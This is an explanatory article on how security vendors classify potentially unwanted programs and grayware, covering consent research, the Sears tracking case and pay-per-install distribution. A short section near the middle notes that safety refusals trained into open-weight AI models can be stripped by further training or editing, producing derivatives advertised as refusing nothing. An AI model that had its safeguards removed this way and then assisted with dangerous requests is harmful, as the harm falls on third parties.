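# Criteria for classifying potentially unwanted programs and grayware, and whether they fit altered AI models

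## What security vendors mean by potentially unwanted software

A potentially unwanted program (PUP) is software that a security company flags because users may not want it, although it does not meet the company's definition of malware. Malware compromises the user's security, for example by stealing data or opening a backdoor that lets an outsider control the machine. A PUP usually does something less serious. Suppose someone downloads a free video converter, and its installer also adds a browser toolbar that changes the search page and shows advertisements. The only notice is a line in the license agreement, which the user scrolled past before clicking "I agree". The converter works, the toolbar steals no passwords, and the toolbar's publisher can truthfully claim that the user accepted the terms.

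In ESJ's *Q&A* (2005), an interview in a trade publication, Bruce Hughes, a researcher at the antivirus company Trend Micro, gave an example of how rarely users read the licenses they accept. He recalled a company that promised $5 to anyone who read 25 pages into its license, and said the software was installed 40,000 times before anyone asked for the money.

### Why "virus" did not fit

Security vendors make products that detect, block or remove software. They became known for detecting code that copies itself, such as viruses, and hardly anyone disputed their right to remove it. *Counting Spyware Detections* (2005), a white paper from the vendor McAfee, noted that the definition of a virus was precise enough for mathematics, while "spyware" had no established legal or industry-wide definition.

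In December 2004, three McAfee researchers, Prabhat Singh, Fraser Howard and Joe Telafici, compared adware and spyware with malware in the industry journal Virus Bulletin. They divided malware behavior into six parts: installation, survey (searching for more machines to infect), replication, concealment, injection into other programs, and payload (whatever the program exists to do). Adware and spyware share most of these behaviors. They set themselves to start with the computer, they often hide, they carry a payload, and some inject code into the browser. But they do not survey or replicate. The researchers remarked that programs that did would count as worms, and nobody would question the legality of detecting them.

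These programs also looked like products. According to McAfee's white paper, many PUPs were complete packages with installers, uninstallers, read-me files and license agreements. The same binary file could appear in 15 or more of these packages, and also in packages that McAfee did not want to flag, so a vendor could not simply declare the file bad. According to a column in eWeek, another trade publication, vendors might even treat the same program as legitimate in one case and as a PUP in another, depending on the business practices of the company behind it.

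Singh, Howard and Telafici wrote that vendors frequently received legal notices from companies whose programs they detected. Gator, an adware company, sued the anti-spyware maker PC Pitstop for defamation over the word "spyware". Network Computing reported that after an out-of-court settlement, PC Pitstop stopped using the word for Gator's product but kept helping people remove it.

A milder word than "spyware" could help vendors avoid lawsuits. *Can't Trust Spyware Protection?* (Brandt, 2005) reports that some vendors had turned to "grayware" and "potentially unwanted programs" because adware companies objected to "spyware" as inherently negative. David Moll, chief executive of the anti-spyware firm Webroot, thought the new names would confuse people who were only beginning to understand the old one. One of the Trend Micro interviewees in ESJ asked what a new word achieves if it means the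 same thing and only keeps someone from suing.

Some people knowingly accept advertising in exchange for a free program, so "spyware" is a poor description of what they have agreed to. Microsoft had this exchange in mind when it published criteria for what it then called "potentially unwanted software". *Spyware Taxonomy Evolving* (Cherry, 2005) describes the criteria as an attempt to balance users' security and privacy against the interests of developers trying out new business models.

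### PUP, PUA, grayware, adware, spyware

"PUP" seems to have come from McAfee. TechTarget's *What is a potentially unwanted program (PUP)?* credits the company with the term, and the early evidence is consistent with that. *Symantec, McAfee Offer New Versions of Virus Protection* (Grevstad, September 2003) reported that McAfee's new VirusScan detected "unwanted applications" such as spyware, adware and web dialers, which make a modem call expensive numbers. On 17 December, a customer posted *Potencialy unwanted program* (2003) on Dell's support forum, asking what McAfee's online scanner had found under that label and could not clean. By May 2004, McAfee's parent company, Network Associates (2004), was using the phrase "potentially unwanted programs" in a press release. The term may have been used earlier elsewhere.

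Fortinet had defined "grayware" in print by December 2004, in its *FortiGate-100A Administration Guide* (2004), the manual for a network firewall. It defined grayware as unsolicited commercial software that gets onto computers, often without the user's consent or knowledge. Fortinet considered such software mostly an annoyance, but one that could slow a system down or be used for malicious ends. Use of the term has never been fully consistent. DQ Channels' *Fortinet launches FortiOS 2.8 for grayware protection*, a trade report on the firewall's software, called grayware "malicious applications", and later Fortinet documentation lists it as a type of malware. Trend Micro's *Spyware and Grayware* applies the term to spyware, adware, dialers, and joke programs that open and close the CD tray.

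Some of the terms vendors use describe what a program does, while others express a judgment about it. Adware shows advertisements and often collects browsing data to target them. Spyware gathers information about the user and passes it to someone else. "Potentially unwanted program" (PUP) expresses a vendor's judgment that the user may not want the program, as does "potentially unwanted application" (PUA), the term Microsoft and Sophos prefer. "Grayware" is the informal name for everything between clearly acceptable software and malware. A program can be both adware and a PUP, but adware that gets proper consent and uninstalls on request may not be classified as a PUP. Spyware can be grayware or malware, since a program that steals passwords meets any vendor's definition of malware.

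Vendors also differ over what makes a program unwanted. McAfee (2022), in its PUP policy, weighs a program's risks against how well it notifies users, obtains their consent and leaves them in control. Sophos' *Adware and PUAs* instead describes PUAs as programs that are not malicious but are generally unsuitable for most business networks, such as remote administration tools. A network administrator may know exactly what such a tool does, and have been fully notified, but still not want it on the company's machines.

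### The Anti-Spyware Coalition's definition

By 2005, differing definitions and criteria had become a nuisance to the vendors themselves. Paul Bryan of Microsoft complained in eWeek's *The Chaotic World of Defining Spyware* that these differences limited what the industry could do together. McAfee had compared the number of detections that anti-spyware products claimed, which ranged from 384 for its own consumer product to 118,060 for its rival PestPatrol. Much of the gap arose because some vendors counted every file and registry entry of a program separately. Part of it came from disagreement about scope, since nearly 70% of the files in PestPatrol's encyclopedia belonged to categories that McAfee generally treated as Trojan horses (malware that poses as something harmless).

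The Anti-Spyware Coalition, an alliance of software companies, security firms and consumer groups under the leadership of the Center for Democracy and Technology, tried to supply a common definition. It published a draft in July 2005 and the final text in October. The Register printed the result, which covers "spyware and other potentially unwanted technologies". A technology falls under the definition if someone deploys it without appropriate user consent, and/or implements it in ways that impair the user's control over:

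- material changes that affect the user's experience, privacy or system security;
- the use of system resources, including the choice of programs on the computer;
- the collection, use and distribution of personal or other sensitive information.

Because the definition says "and/or", either missing consent or impaired control is enough to meet it. A toolbar that the user knowingly accepted still qualifies if it prevents the user from restoring the old search page, and so does one that can be removed with a single click if nobody properly agreed to it. According to eWeek's *Coalition Publishes Spyware Guide* (2005), the July draft referred to impaired control; the final version also includes missing consent. The word "appropriate" leaves the most room for argument, since the toolbar's publisher will maintain that the license was sufficient consent.

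Ari Schwartz of the Center for Democracy and Technology told eWeek that the underlying technology is "neither good nor bad", and that the trouble lies in what programs do with it. The definition rested on this premise, so the coalition listed technologies, from keystroke loggers to advertisers' cookies, and explained why a user might not want each one. Schwartz gave the example of the rootkit, a program that hides deep in the system. The coalition objected to the hiding. If a program is on a machine, he said, someone should have meant it to be there and it should be easy to identify. The premise fits McAfee's finding that PUPs and unobjectionable packages can contain the same files, and it means that a vendor cannot choose a label by looking at code alone.

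The coalition defined the "user" as the system's owner or the owner's designated administrator. This changes little for a home computer, but in an office it means the user is the employer's IT department, not the employee at the keyboard. Monitoring software that the department installs therefore has the user's consent even if the employee being monitored has never heard of it. By contrast, McAfee's 2022 policy requires tracking software to show a notice that is easily visible to all affected users before it collects anything.

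The Anti-Spyware Coalition offered a definition, a risk model for rating programs and a process for disputes, but vendors did not have to adopt them and still made the final decisions about their own products. Critics had warned that publishers would design their software around any fixed definition and then claim to be legitimate. The coalition replied that it had left enough latitude in the wording to prevent this. That latitude also means that two vendors can apply the same wording to the same toolbar and disagree.

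### Microsoft's classes

Microsoft's criteria matter partly because its antivirus program comes with every modern version of Windows. The company has revised them more than once. Johnson (2013), of Microsoft's malware team, described an overhaul that made the criteria for potentially unwanted software fewer and more focused. The team wanted to protect customers without dictating their experience of Windows or becoming "the Internet-police".

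Microsoft now sorts software that raises concern into the following classes.

| Class | What puts software there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Microsoft has too little data to judge it | A warning, which the user can override |
| Malware | It compromises security, as ransomware and password stealers do | Microsoft Defender Antivirus tries to block it |
| Unwanted software | It fails to keep the user informed and in control | Detection for all Defender Antivirus users |
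| Potentially unwanted application (PUA) | It fits one of seven listed categories, such as advertising or bundling software | A warning or a block, where PUA protection is on |
| Tampering software | It lowers the security of the device, for example by disabling antivirus software | No general action stated |
| Vulnerable software | It has flaws that attackers can exploit | No general action stated |

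Microsoft treats "unwanted software" and "potentially unwanted applications" (PUA) as separate categories. It classifies software as unwanted based on how it treats the user: hiding its presence, installing things without permission, making alarming claims about the device's health, or using misleading prompts to hinder removal. PUA is defined by a list of software types, which includes advertising software, marketing software that monitors users for research, software that tries to evade security products, and software that other trusted vendors already detect. Torrent clients and cryptocurrency miners count as PUA only on enterprise machines.

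The free converter illustrates the difference between the two classes. Bundling means installing or offering other software together with the program the user asked for. If the converter's installer offers another company's toolbar, Microsoft defines it as bundling software, and therefore a PUA, even if it makes the offer openly. If it installs the toolbar without permission, or without making clear how the toolbar relates to the converter, it belongs with unwanted software because of what Microsoft calls "lack of choice". McAfee's policy is more lenient toward the open offer, because sufficient notice and real consent can make a bundle acceptable.

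The consequences differ too. Microsoft writes that it identifies unwanted software "as malware" for all Defender users, whereas PUAs "aren't considered malware". Microsoft draws this distinction less sharply in its consumer help, where it describes a spectrum from clean apps to malware and uses "PUA" for the whole gray area in between.

Whether software is classed as tampering or vulnerable does not depend on what the user wants. A driver with an accidental flaw may come from an honest publisher and do exactly what its buyer expects, yet still let an attacker shut down critical processes.

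### What a label does in practice

A label can lead to anything from a warning to removal, and the default setting often determines which. Microsoft warns users about unknown software because new malware circulates for a while before anyone identifies it, but the warning is explicitly not a block. For PUAs, Windows can show a warning and let the user decide. Fortinet's 2004 firewall was more permissive and left every new grayware category off until an administrator enabled it. Sophos advises customers to remove a PUA if they decide it does not suit their workplace. McAfee reserves the right to block any program that fails its criteria.

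Small changes in a rating can therefore matter a good deal to a publisher. *Adware Tries to Climb Out of the Muck* (Seltzer, 2005) reports that in July 2005 the vendor Sunbelt Software lowered its rating of some programs from the adware company WhenU to "low" and changed the default recommendation from "remove" to "ignore". Sunbelt still detected the programs, but users who followed the default would now keep them.

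### Model weights, derivatives and refusals

AI models may have a gray area of their own. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set by training and determine how the model responds. When a developer publishes the weights on a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face, other people can download them and change them by further training, merging, compression or direct editing. The result is a model derivative. Many developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon, but these refusals depend on the weights, so an alteration can remove them. Someone who downloads a derivative advertised as refusing nothing gets what the publisher promised, and any harm may fall on other people. Someone whose download behaves in ways that its model card (the description published with it) omits or denies is more like the person with the toolbar.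 Vendors built their criteria around consent, disclosure and control, and it is an open question whether those criteria can classify both cases or only the one in which the user is deceived.

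## Consent and disclosure

The toolbar's publisher can point to the click on "I agree" as proof of consent. But the click only shows that a license was on the screen and that the user wanted to get past it. Whether the user really consented to the toolbar depends on four things:

- the publisher gave notice, by stating the relevant facts somewhere the user could find them;
- the user saw the notice;
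- the user understood what it would mean for them;
- the user agreed freely, with a real chance to refuse and without trickery or pressure.

Any of these can fail even if the ones before it hold. The converter's user was shown a notice about the toolbar but scrolled past it. Another user might read that the program will "enhance your search experience" and not realize that it will change their search page. A third might understand the offer but find no option to decline the toolbar and keep the converter.

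Vendors tend to cover all of this with the words "notice" and "consent". An analyst can inspect an installer but can't tell what the person who clicked through it understood, so the rules mostly describe screens, wording and buttons. They assume that a well-designed screen leads to an informed choice.

### What the rules require

"Lack of choice" is one of Microsoft's categories of unwanted software. It covers software that fails to give prominent notice of its behavior, purpose and intent, or to make clear when it is active. It also covers software that bypasses browser or operating system consent dialogs, or falsely claims to come from Microsoft. Software must not mislead or coerce people into decisions about their device. A program that stores or transmits the user's data or activities must notify the user and get their consent, and it may not include a setting that hides what it is doing.

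The word "prominent" means that a publisher has to do more than mention the facts somewhere. The bans on coercion and on bypassing dialogs protect the user's freedom to refuse. Microsoft's list is weakest at ensuring that users understand what they are told. The company refers to "informed choices", but the list doesn't require plain language, so a large notice full of legal jargon might meet the criteria if they are read literally. An analyst could still object that the notice is misleading.

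AppEsteem, a company that certifies consumer software, has separate rules for visibility and clarity. It publishes a list of "Deceptors", programs that break its more serious rules, and security vendors use this list to decide what to flag or block. AppEsteem's *ACR Compliance Skill for AI Coding Tools, and the complete ACR reference* contains 131 Application Compliance Requirements (ACRs) as of August 2026. Breaking any of the 57 "Deceptor-level" requirements can put a program on the list, while breaking any of the other 74 only disqualifies it from certification.

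ACR-045 requires publishers to describe the program's purpose, its main effects on the computer, and its significant functions and settings changes. The description must be visible, easy to read, and written in clear and straightforward language. Under ACR-046, disclosures and options must be conspicuous and visible without scrolling or any other user action. Disclosures about payments, system changes or reduced security must also be close to the button the user is meant to press.

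Only ACR-046 is Deceptor-level. A publisher who puts the toolbar disclosure at the bottom of a scroll box therefore risks having the program blocked, while one who makes it visible but confusing may only be denied certification. This may be because testers can see at once whether a screen needs scrolling but have to judge whether a disclosure is clear. A confusing disclosure that is intended to deceive users could still get the program blocked, because it would break another Deceptor-level rule, ACR-014.

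AppEsteem comes closest to requiring all four parts of consent when a program weakens the computer's security, for example by mining cryptocurrency or monitoring the keyboard. ACR-007 then requires "informed user consent". The publisher must explain what will happen, the risks and how the program reduces them, and must offer simple "Accept" and "Decline" options. In April 2026 AppEsteem still advised publishers only to "obtain user consent", although its instructions to testers already contained the fuller definition. By August its advice to publishers also called for informed consent, with the risks explained.

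Google's *Unwanted Software Policy* uses nearly the same wording as ACR-045 on clear, visible language and applies it to "all principal and significant functions". It adds that users must have a "meaningful opportunity to review and approve" the important installation options and system changes. Google suggests that an installer could list each proposed settings change, mention that the program collects personal data, and link to further details. In this design, the on-screen text has to give users enough information to decide without opening the linked details.

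| Rule | Giving notice | Getting it seen | Getting it understood | Free agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, "lack of choice" | Behavior, purpose and intent | Notice must be prominent | No explicit plain-language test | No coercion, misleading claims or bypassed dialogs |
| ACR-045 | Purpose, main effects, significant functions and settings changes | Clearly visible and easy to read | Clear and straightforward language | Not covered |
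| ACR-046 | Applies to disclosures required elsewhere | Visible without scrolling | Not covered | Clear way to turn options on and off |
| Google's policy | All principal and significant functions | Clearly visible and easy to read | Clear and straightforward language | Meaningful chance to review and approve |

Google's policy treats disclosure as especially important when data collection is a non-obvious feature of a program. Google (2017) applied the same idea to Android apps, including those from outside its own store. An app that collects and transmits personal data unrelated to its function must first highlight how it will use the data and obtain affirmative consent. Google's example is a crash report that includes a list of the other apps on the phone, which few people would expect.

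### Opt-in, opt-out and license-only disclosure

Some ways of asking for agreement are much better evidence of consent than others. For example, if a converter comes with a toolbar, an opt-in installer adds the toolbar only if the user actively accepts it, such as by ticking an empty box. With opt-out, the box is already ticked, and the user has to notice and clear it. With license-only disclosure, the toolbar is mentioned only in the converter's license terms, and the user can refuse it only by refusing the converter too.

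When a user ticks a box to accept an offer, that is reasonable evidence that they saw it. If the box was already ticked and the user left it alone, they may have wanted the program or never looked at the box. Disclosure only in the license agreement shows little more than that the publisher gave notice. AppEsteem's ACR-042 requires publishers to get explicit permission, meaning "more than opt-out", before they install unrelated programs. Under ACR-055, declining may not take more steps than accepting.

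In the 2000s, disclosure made only in a license could do little to inform users. Edelman's *Kazaa Installation* documented with screenshots that in February 2005 the installer of the file-sharing program Kazaa presented license texts of 47, 72 and 63 on-screen pages. His *Comparison of Unwanted Software Installed by P2P Programs* found that the 7,767-word license of a competitor, eDonkey, filled 90 on-screen pages, partly because the window was so narrow that each line held three to five words. eDonkey's installer had also merged several licenses into a single scroll box, so anyone looking for the terms of one bundled program would have had to work through all of them.

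New York's attorney general objected to this kind of disclosure in a suit against Intermix. According to Edelman's *Does Jeeves Ask for Permission?*, the complaint alleged that programs sometimes arrived with no notice, and sometimes with hidden or misleading disclosures that users were unlikely to notice or understand.

People agree to unusual terms in documents they don't read. *Reconsidering Privacy Choices* cites research by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), who found that people overwhelmingly accepted privacy policies that had them give up naming rights to their first child and share all their data with the US National Security Agency. Their acceptance probably doesn't mean that most people are willing to give up the right to name their child.

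Some rules still let publishers rely on the license. AppEsteem tells its testers that the installer and offers must disclose how a program makes money, such as through advertising or a changed search provider, and that a mention in the documents alone is not enough. But before testers fail a program for installing something undisclosed, they must check the license, privacy policy and read-me file as well as the screens. AppEsteem also accepts firewall changes, and tasks that bypass the Windows prompt for administrator rights, if the publisher discloses them in those documents. This seems to conflict with ACR-046, which requires disclosures of reduced security to appear next to the button. A firewall change mentioned only in the license could pass or fail depending on which instruction the tester follows.

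### What happens when people get a short notice

Nathaniel Good, Jens Grossklags and their colleagues ran two experiments on whether better notices lead to different choices. *User Choices and Regret* (Good and Grossklags 2006) describes the first, in which 31 people configured computers and decided which programs to install. Some of the programs contained spyware that the license disclosed.

*Stopping Spyware at the Gate* (2005) found that people noticed short notices more often than licenses and found them more useful, but the notices had no significant effect on what they installed. If a program seemed useful enough, people often installed it whatever came with it. Privacy and security mattered more when they had to choose between two similar programs. Vague wording in either licenses or short notices could make people feel safer than they were. When the researchers told people what they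 had agreed to, many regretted it. Goldman quotes the main findings in *Study on User Consent and Spyware*.

The second experiment was larger and had quite different results. Good, Grossklags and colleagues (2007), in *Noticing Notice*, analyzed the choices of 222 people, most of them students under 25, who received $20 each. The researchers built a simulated installer that recorded every click and the time spent on each screen. Each person went through it for three real products with the brand names removed: a weather program, a browser toolbar and a file-sharing program.

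Everyone who completed an installation passed a screen with the full license. One group got nothing else. A second group also got a short summary of the license on the first screen, before installation. A third group got the same summary immediately after installation, with the chance to uninstall.

At the end of the study, the researchers showed every participant the short notice for each program and asked whether they would install it. If someone had installed a program and now said no, the researchers counted that as regret. In the table, "installed" means the person still had the program at the end, so it excludes people who removed it after the later notice.

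| Program and measure | No short notice | Short notice before | Short notice after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather: installed | 70.3% | 29.5% | 22.5% |
| Weather: installers who would still choose it | 2.2% | 30.4% | 22.2% |
| Toolbar: installed | 90.6% | 71.8% | 67.5% |
| Toolbar: installers who would still choose it | 62.1% | 82.1% | 87.0% |
| File sharing: installed | 85.9% | 30.8% | 23.8% |
| File sharing: installers who would still choose it | 18.2% | 33.3% | 47.4% |

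Short notices produced a statistically significant reduction in installations of each of the three programs. The drop was very large for the weather and file-sharing programs and smaller for the toolbar, which most people still wanted once they knew the terms.

The toolbar figures suggest that short notices mostly prevented installations people would have regretted, without scaring off people who would have been happy with the program. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of each group that ended up with a toolbar they wanted, which was about 56% with no short notice and 59% with either form of notice. The share that ended up with one they didn't want was about 34% with no short notice, 13% with a notice before and 9% with a notice after. The file-sharing program fits this pattern less well, because the share that ended up content with it also fell, from about 16% to 10% or 11%.

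The results also suggest that a license is a poor form of notice. In the group with the later notice, 11.3% of people cancelled the weather program at the license screen, while 51.3% removed it when they reached the summary, even though they had already passed a license containing the same information. Only 1.4% of all subjects said they often read licenses thoroughly.

In the group with no short notice, people who spent more time reading the license sometimes had more regret than those who spent less. One woman who had seen the notice said she was "befuddled by the language".

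### Why so many people still regretted installing

About 70% of those who installed the weather program after being shown a notice said at the end that they wouldn't choose it. The installation rate implies that this figure is based on only about 23 people, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

Judging by the reading times, the explanation seems to be that most installers did not read the notice on their screen and learned what was in it from the survey. People who installed the weather program after being shown the short notice spent an average of 3.4 seconds on that screen. Installers in the group with no short notice, who had nothing comparable to read, spent 1.9 seconds on the same screen, and the difference was not significant. People who saw the notice and declined to install spent 59.2 seconds.

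Reading may only partly explain who declined. Even without a short notice, people who declined the weather program spent 13.5 seconds on the first screen, compared with 1.9 seconds for those who installed it. Some people are probably more careful, or already had doubts about the program.

More of the people who kept the program read a notice when it appeared after installation. They spent an average of 14.5 seconds on it. Good and colleagues think that people are too absorbed in completing an installation to notice a warning during it, and can take in more once they have finished. But some may then keep a program they dislike because it is already installed, so a later notice may leave them less free to decide.

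Notices made a large difference in 2007 but no significant difference in 2005. One likely reason is that the 2005 study had only 31 participants, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The design had also changed. The researchers had learned that people quickly dismiss pop-up warnings, so they built the notice into the installer. Removing the brand names may have mattered too, since a person who already wants Kazaa has a reason to ignore a notice about it.

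The experiment has other limits. The subjects were young and used to computers, and nothing they installed could harm them. Asking people whether they want a program right after showing them its drawbacks may also encourage them to say no. Microsoft, which had an interest in how the industry defined spyware, funded the work. The notices probably still had some effect, given how much installation fell, but installation rates could be quite different for older users, or for someone at home who badly needs a converter.

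The researchers warned that enhanced notices for every program would probably make people ignore them where the risk was greatest. This supports Google's approach of asking for the most prominent disclosure where a program does something unexpected. The researchers also proposed delaying the final step of installation, letting people try software in isolation from the rest of the computer, and making it easy to restore the machine to its earlier state.

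### The Sears case

In 2009 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, took action against Sears Holdings Management Corporation, which had disclosed its tracking in a license. The company had invited visitors to the Sears and Kmart websites to join the "My SHC Community" and paid them $10 to take part. It asked them to download "research" software that it said would confidentially track their "online browsing".

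The software collected far more than most people would understand by that phrase. According to the FTC's account, reposted in PogoWasRight's *FTC approves final consent order in Sears tracking software case*, it collected the contents of shopping carts, online bank statements, prescription records, video rentals and library borrowing histories. It also recorded the sender, recipient, subject and size of web-based e-mails, and some activity unrelated to the internet.

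According to the FTC's complaint, Sears disclosed the full extent of the tracking only in a lengthy license at the end of a multi-step registration process. Research Live's *FTC raps Sears over website tracking software* reports that the notice was in the 75th line. The FTC called the inadequate disclosure deceptive, even though the license contained the information.

The invitation made matters worse because a user who read "online browsing" would have had some idea of what the software did, and so less reason to look for more in the license. The 2005 experiment had found a similar problem with vague notices. A prominent but incomplete description can do more harm than no description, because people think they have already been told what the software does.

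Under the settlement, Sears had to stop collecting the data and destroy what it had already collected. For any future tracking software, the FTC required Sears to disclose clearly and prominently what types of data the software would monitor, record or transmit, and whether a third party would use any of that data. The disclosure had to come before installation and be separate from any license. It is similar to the notice given before installation in the 2007 experiment.

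Some thought this was unfair to Sears. A legal commentary on Mondaq described the FTC's action against a company that had "fully disclosed" what it was doing as striking, and as a sign that the agency would hold online tracking to a stringent standard. Alan Charles Raul, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, objected during the public comment period. The FTC's reply (2009) summarized his concern that requiring a separate screen was an attempt to set a new standard. The commissioners approved the final order 4–0 with the requirement in place.

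The case is limited as a precedent. Sears settled without a finding of wrongdoing, so no court decided whether an accurate license was enough. PogoWasRight's *FTC approves Sears Holdings Management Corporation petition to reopen* records that the FTC also later approved a petition from Sears to reopen and modify the order. The case does show that the agency was willing to treat an accurate disclosure as deceptive when people were unlikely to see it.

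### Does honest disclosure settle the matter?

Suppose the toolbar's publisher fixes all of this. The installer shows a short, plain notice that the toolbar will change the search page and sell the user's browsing history. The consent box starts unticked, and declining is as easy as accepting. A user ticks the box because they want the free converter. A security analyst may think this is a terrible bargain, but it isn't obvious that the analyst's opinion should count for more than the user's.

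A post on the blog Freedom to Tinker defends roughly this position for the law, arguing that governments should pursue companies that describe their software misleadingly or withhold an important fact, such as that it can't be uninstalled, and that the law should go little further. Good and colleagues also accept that in an ideal market people would install spyware whenever the trade was in their interest. Their results show that such people exist, since more than 80% of those who installed a toolbar with a short notice still wanted it at the end.

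Regret alone doesn't show that someone didn't consent. Someone who buys a car and later wishes they hadn't has still consented to the purchase. But the regret over the weather program in the experiments didn't come from using it. It came after a survey that only repeated facts from the notice on the installer's first screen. That people changed their answer on seeing the same facts again suggests that they hadn't taken them in the first time, so their regret is evidence that they hadn't given informed consent, rather than that the program was a bad deal.

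Goldman thought that the 2005 study's findings, if correct, disproved many of the assumptions that regulators and anti-spyware advocates make about consumers, and meant that much consumer protection was misdirected. He also mentioned that Eric Howes had identified possible limitations of the study. The later 2007 results weaken Goldman's pessimistic reading. A short notice can change what people do if it appears at a point where they read it.

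Grimmelmann (2020), in *Spyware vs. Spyware*, rejects the idea that a click is enough for consent. Under the principle he calls "Click to Agree", users are bound by whatever terms they accept. He sees some wisdom in it, but thinks it fails against tricks such as a virus that comes with a license agreement. In his view, the law needs a theory of user autonomy that connects people's goals to their choices about software and is realistic about which of their actions reflect genuine choices. On this view, the person who ticked the empty box probably made a choice, unlike the person who scrolled past the license.

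More recent research on privacy suggests that even an honest notice can leave people poorly informed. In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) tested whether temptation or a rational response to uncertainty better explains why people who say they value privacy give it away so readily. He found that uncertainty about the risks was the better explanation. His finding is relevant to the toolbar, although he didn't study installers. "We sell your browsing history" is clear, but few readers could say who will buy the history or what the buyers will do with it. Cofone argues for more transparency and for rules flexible enough to adapt as circumstances change. For software, that is a reason to let people withdraw their consent once they know more.

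Consent is also limited because people can accept a bad bargain only for themselves, however clear the notice is. Someone who installs a keystroke logger on a shared computer may understand it completely while their partner knows nothing about it. Like McAfee, AppEsteem therefore requires monitoring software to disclose itself to the person being monitored, through a visible icon or a notification at login. Good and colleagues similarly ask whether tolerating spyware that lets outsiders take control of a computer should remain a private choice, because the outsiders can use the machine against others on the network.

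When only the user is affected, though, it seems right to judge a vendor's response by whether it lets people choose a bad bargain. A warning that explains what the toolbar does and lets the user keep it works much like the notice after installation in the 2007 experiment. People who never read the terms get another chance to decide, and people who wanted the toolbar lose only a few seconds. Automatic removal is harder to justify because it takes the choice away from both groups. AppEsteem notes that security products can block or remove a listed Deceptor without asking the user. That is reasonable if the publisher obtained the original agreement by deception, but not if the user read a plain notice and agreed.

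## Bundling and distribution

A toolbar is included in a converter's installer because someone pays to have it there. The toolbar's publisher usually didn't write the converter and may not know it exists. Several companies can operate between the two publishers, and each sees only part of what happens to the user. Even if the toolbar's notice is honest, a false warning may have led the user to it, or the user may have accepted the toolbar along with seven other programs.

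### Needed components and paid offers

Some bundling is unremarkable. A video converter may need another company's library to read a certain format, so its installer also installs the library. Asking users about the library separately would serve little purpose, because the converter wouldn't work without it. But the converter works just as well without a bundled toolbar, and many people would want one and not the other.

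McAfee accepts both kinds of bundling on certain conditions. If a bundled component is required, the installer must disclose this and let the user cancel the whole installation. If an installer makes several offers, it may not reverse the order of the buttons between screens, because people who click in the same place each time would accept an offer by mistake. Each bundled installer must also meet the same standards of notice, consent and control as the main one.

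Microsoft's bundling category is stricter. An installer that offers an additional program, even openly and honestly, is a PUA if that program comes from a different company or the main software can run without it. A converter's installer that offers the same publisher's photo editor therefore falls into the category. Read literally, the category also includes an installer that offers another company's library, even if the converter can't run without it. Microsoft probably doesn't intend this, since installers rarely present a library as an offer.

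Microsoft classes software as unwanted, the more serious category, if it bundles or downloads other unwanted software. It can therefore class an installer as unwanted because of one program the installer carries, even if the installer's screens are faultless.

AppEsteem separates components from offers more explicitly. ACR-109 forbids bundlers to install programs that the user didn't choose, but exempts libraries and other files that belong to the main program. A publisher could try to exploit this exemption by claiming that the converter needs the toolbar. AppEsteem fails an installer that withholds the converter from users who decline an extra that it doesn't need. However, it tells testers to check the offer's disclosures to see whether the extra is needed, so a tester who relied on the disclosures alone could miss a false claim.

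### A pay-per-install sale, step by step

In the pay-per-install trade, publishers pay distributors for each computer on which they get a program installed. Two papers from the 2016 USENIX Security Symposium examine this trade. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software*, by Thomas, Elices Crespo and colleagues, studies it from inside the networks that run it. *Measuring PUP Prevalence and PUP Distribution through Pay-Per-Install Services*, by Kotzias, Bilge and Caballero, starts from the computers where the programs were installed.

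With the toolbar and the converter, a sale would go like this:

1. The toolbar's publisher, known in the trade as the advertiser, gives its program to a pay-per-install network. It bids a price per installation and can limit the offer to certain countries.
2. An affiliate signs up with the network to supply users. Thomas and colleagues found that this took little more than a name, a website and an estimate of daily installations.
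3. The network wraps the affiliate's program, here the converter, in its own downloader. The affiliate puts the result on a website or uploads it to a download portal.
4. The user runs the downloader, which reports details such as the operating system and browser versions to the network's server. The server replies with between 5 and 50 possible offers for the user's country.
5. The downloader rejects offers that don't suit the machine, for example because the toolbar is already there. It then shows between one and ten of the rest, sometimes all on one screen.
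6. If the user accepts, the downloader installs the extra programs and reports each success to the network with the affiliate's identification number. The advertiser pays the network, and the network gives the affiliate a share.

The affiliate doesn't have to be the converter's author. According to Kotzias and colleagues, some networks let affiliates make money from other people's free programs. Other networks supplied a ready-made program to affiliates who had only a website. Some download portals ran their own networks and offered to wrap programs as publishers uploaded them.

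The price of an installation depended mostly on where the user lived. In 2015 networks advertised about $1.50 for an installation in the United States and $0.80 in the United Kingdom, but $0.02 to $0.10 in most of the world outside North America, Western Europe and Japan. Kotzias and colleagues found similar prices on three networks' websites in June 2016. Networks used these rates to attract affiliates, so advertisers presumably paid somewhat more.

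Advertisers had to earn this money back from the user. Some showed advertisements or sold search traffic. Others sold "speedup" utilities, which showed alarming warnings about the computer until the user paid $30 to $40 for a subscription or removed the program. Uniblue, which made one of these utilities, offered a 70% commission to affiliates, who could buy installations from a network. An affiliate paying $1.50 per American installation would have needed about one paying customer for every 14 to 19 installations to break even.

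Everyone in the distribution chain earned money only if the user accepted the offer, and they earned the same amount whether the user had considered it or clicked carelessly.

### Where consent gets lost

Thomas and colleagues reproduce an offer screen on which one choice, "Express Install", accepts eight programs. Clicking it is very poor evidence that the user wanted any particular one of them. The network largely decided how much to ask the user, though some advertisers could design their own screens. Practices ranged from silent installation to screens where the user could opt out.

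Many users had been misled before they saw any offer. Some networks resold installations to larger ones and gave their affiliates what they called promotional tools. One was a yellow bar across the top of a web page, warning visitors that their Flash player was out of date. Another was a fake video player that prompted them to install a "codec". Both led to a pay-per-install downloader. Someone who thinks they are repairing their video player may read the next screen differently from someone who was looking for free software.

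Some programs were hard to trace to their source because the networks could instruct them to stay dormant for 20 days after installation. By the time advertisements appeared, few users would have connected them with a converter they had installed three weeks earlier.

If the user complains, each party can blame another:

| Party | What it contributes | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser | The toolbar, and the money for each installation | How affiliates attracted the user, and what else came with the toolbar |
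| Affiliate | The converter or website that attracts the user | Which offers the network will choose for a particular computer |
| Network | The downloader, the choice of offers and usually the consent screen | What the affiliate told the user beforehand |

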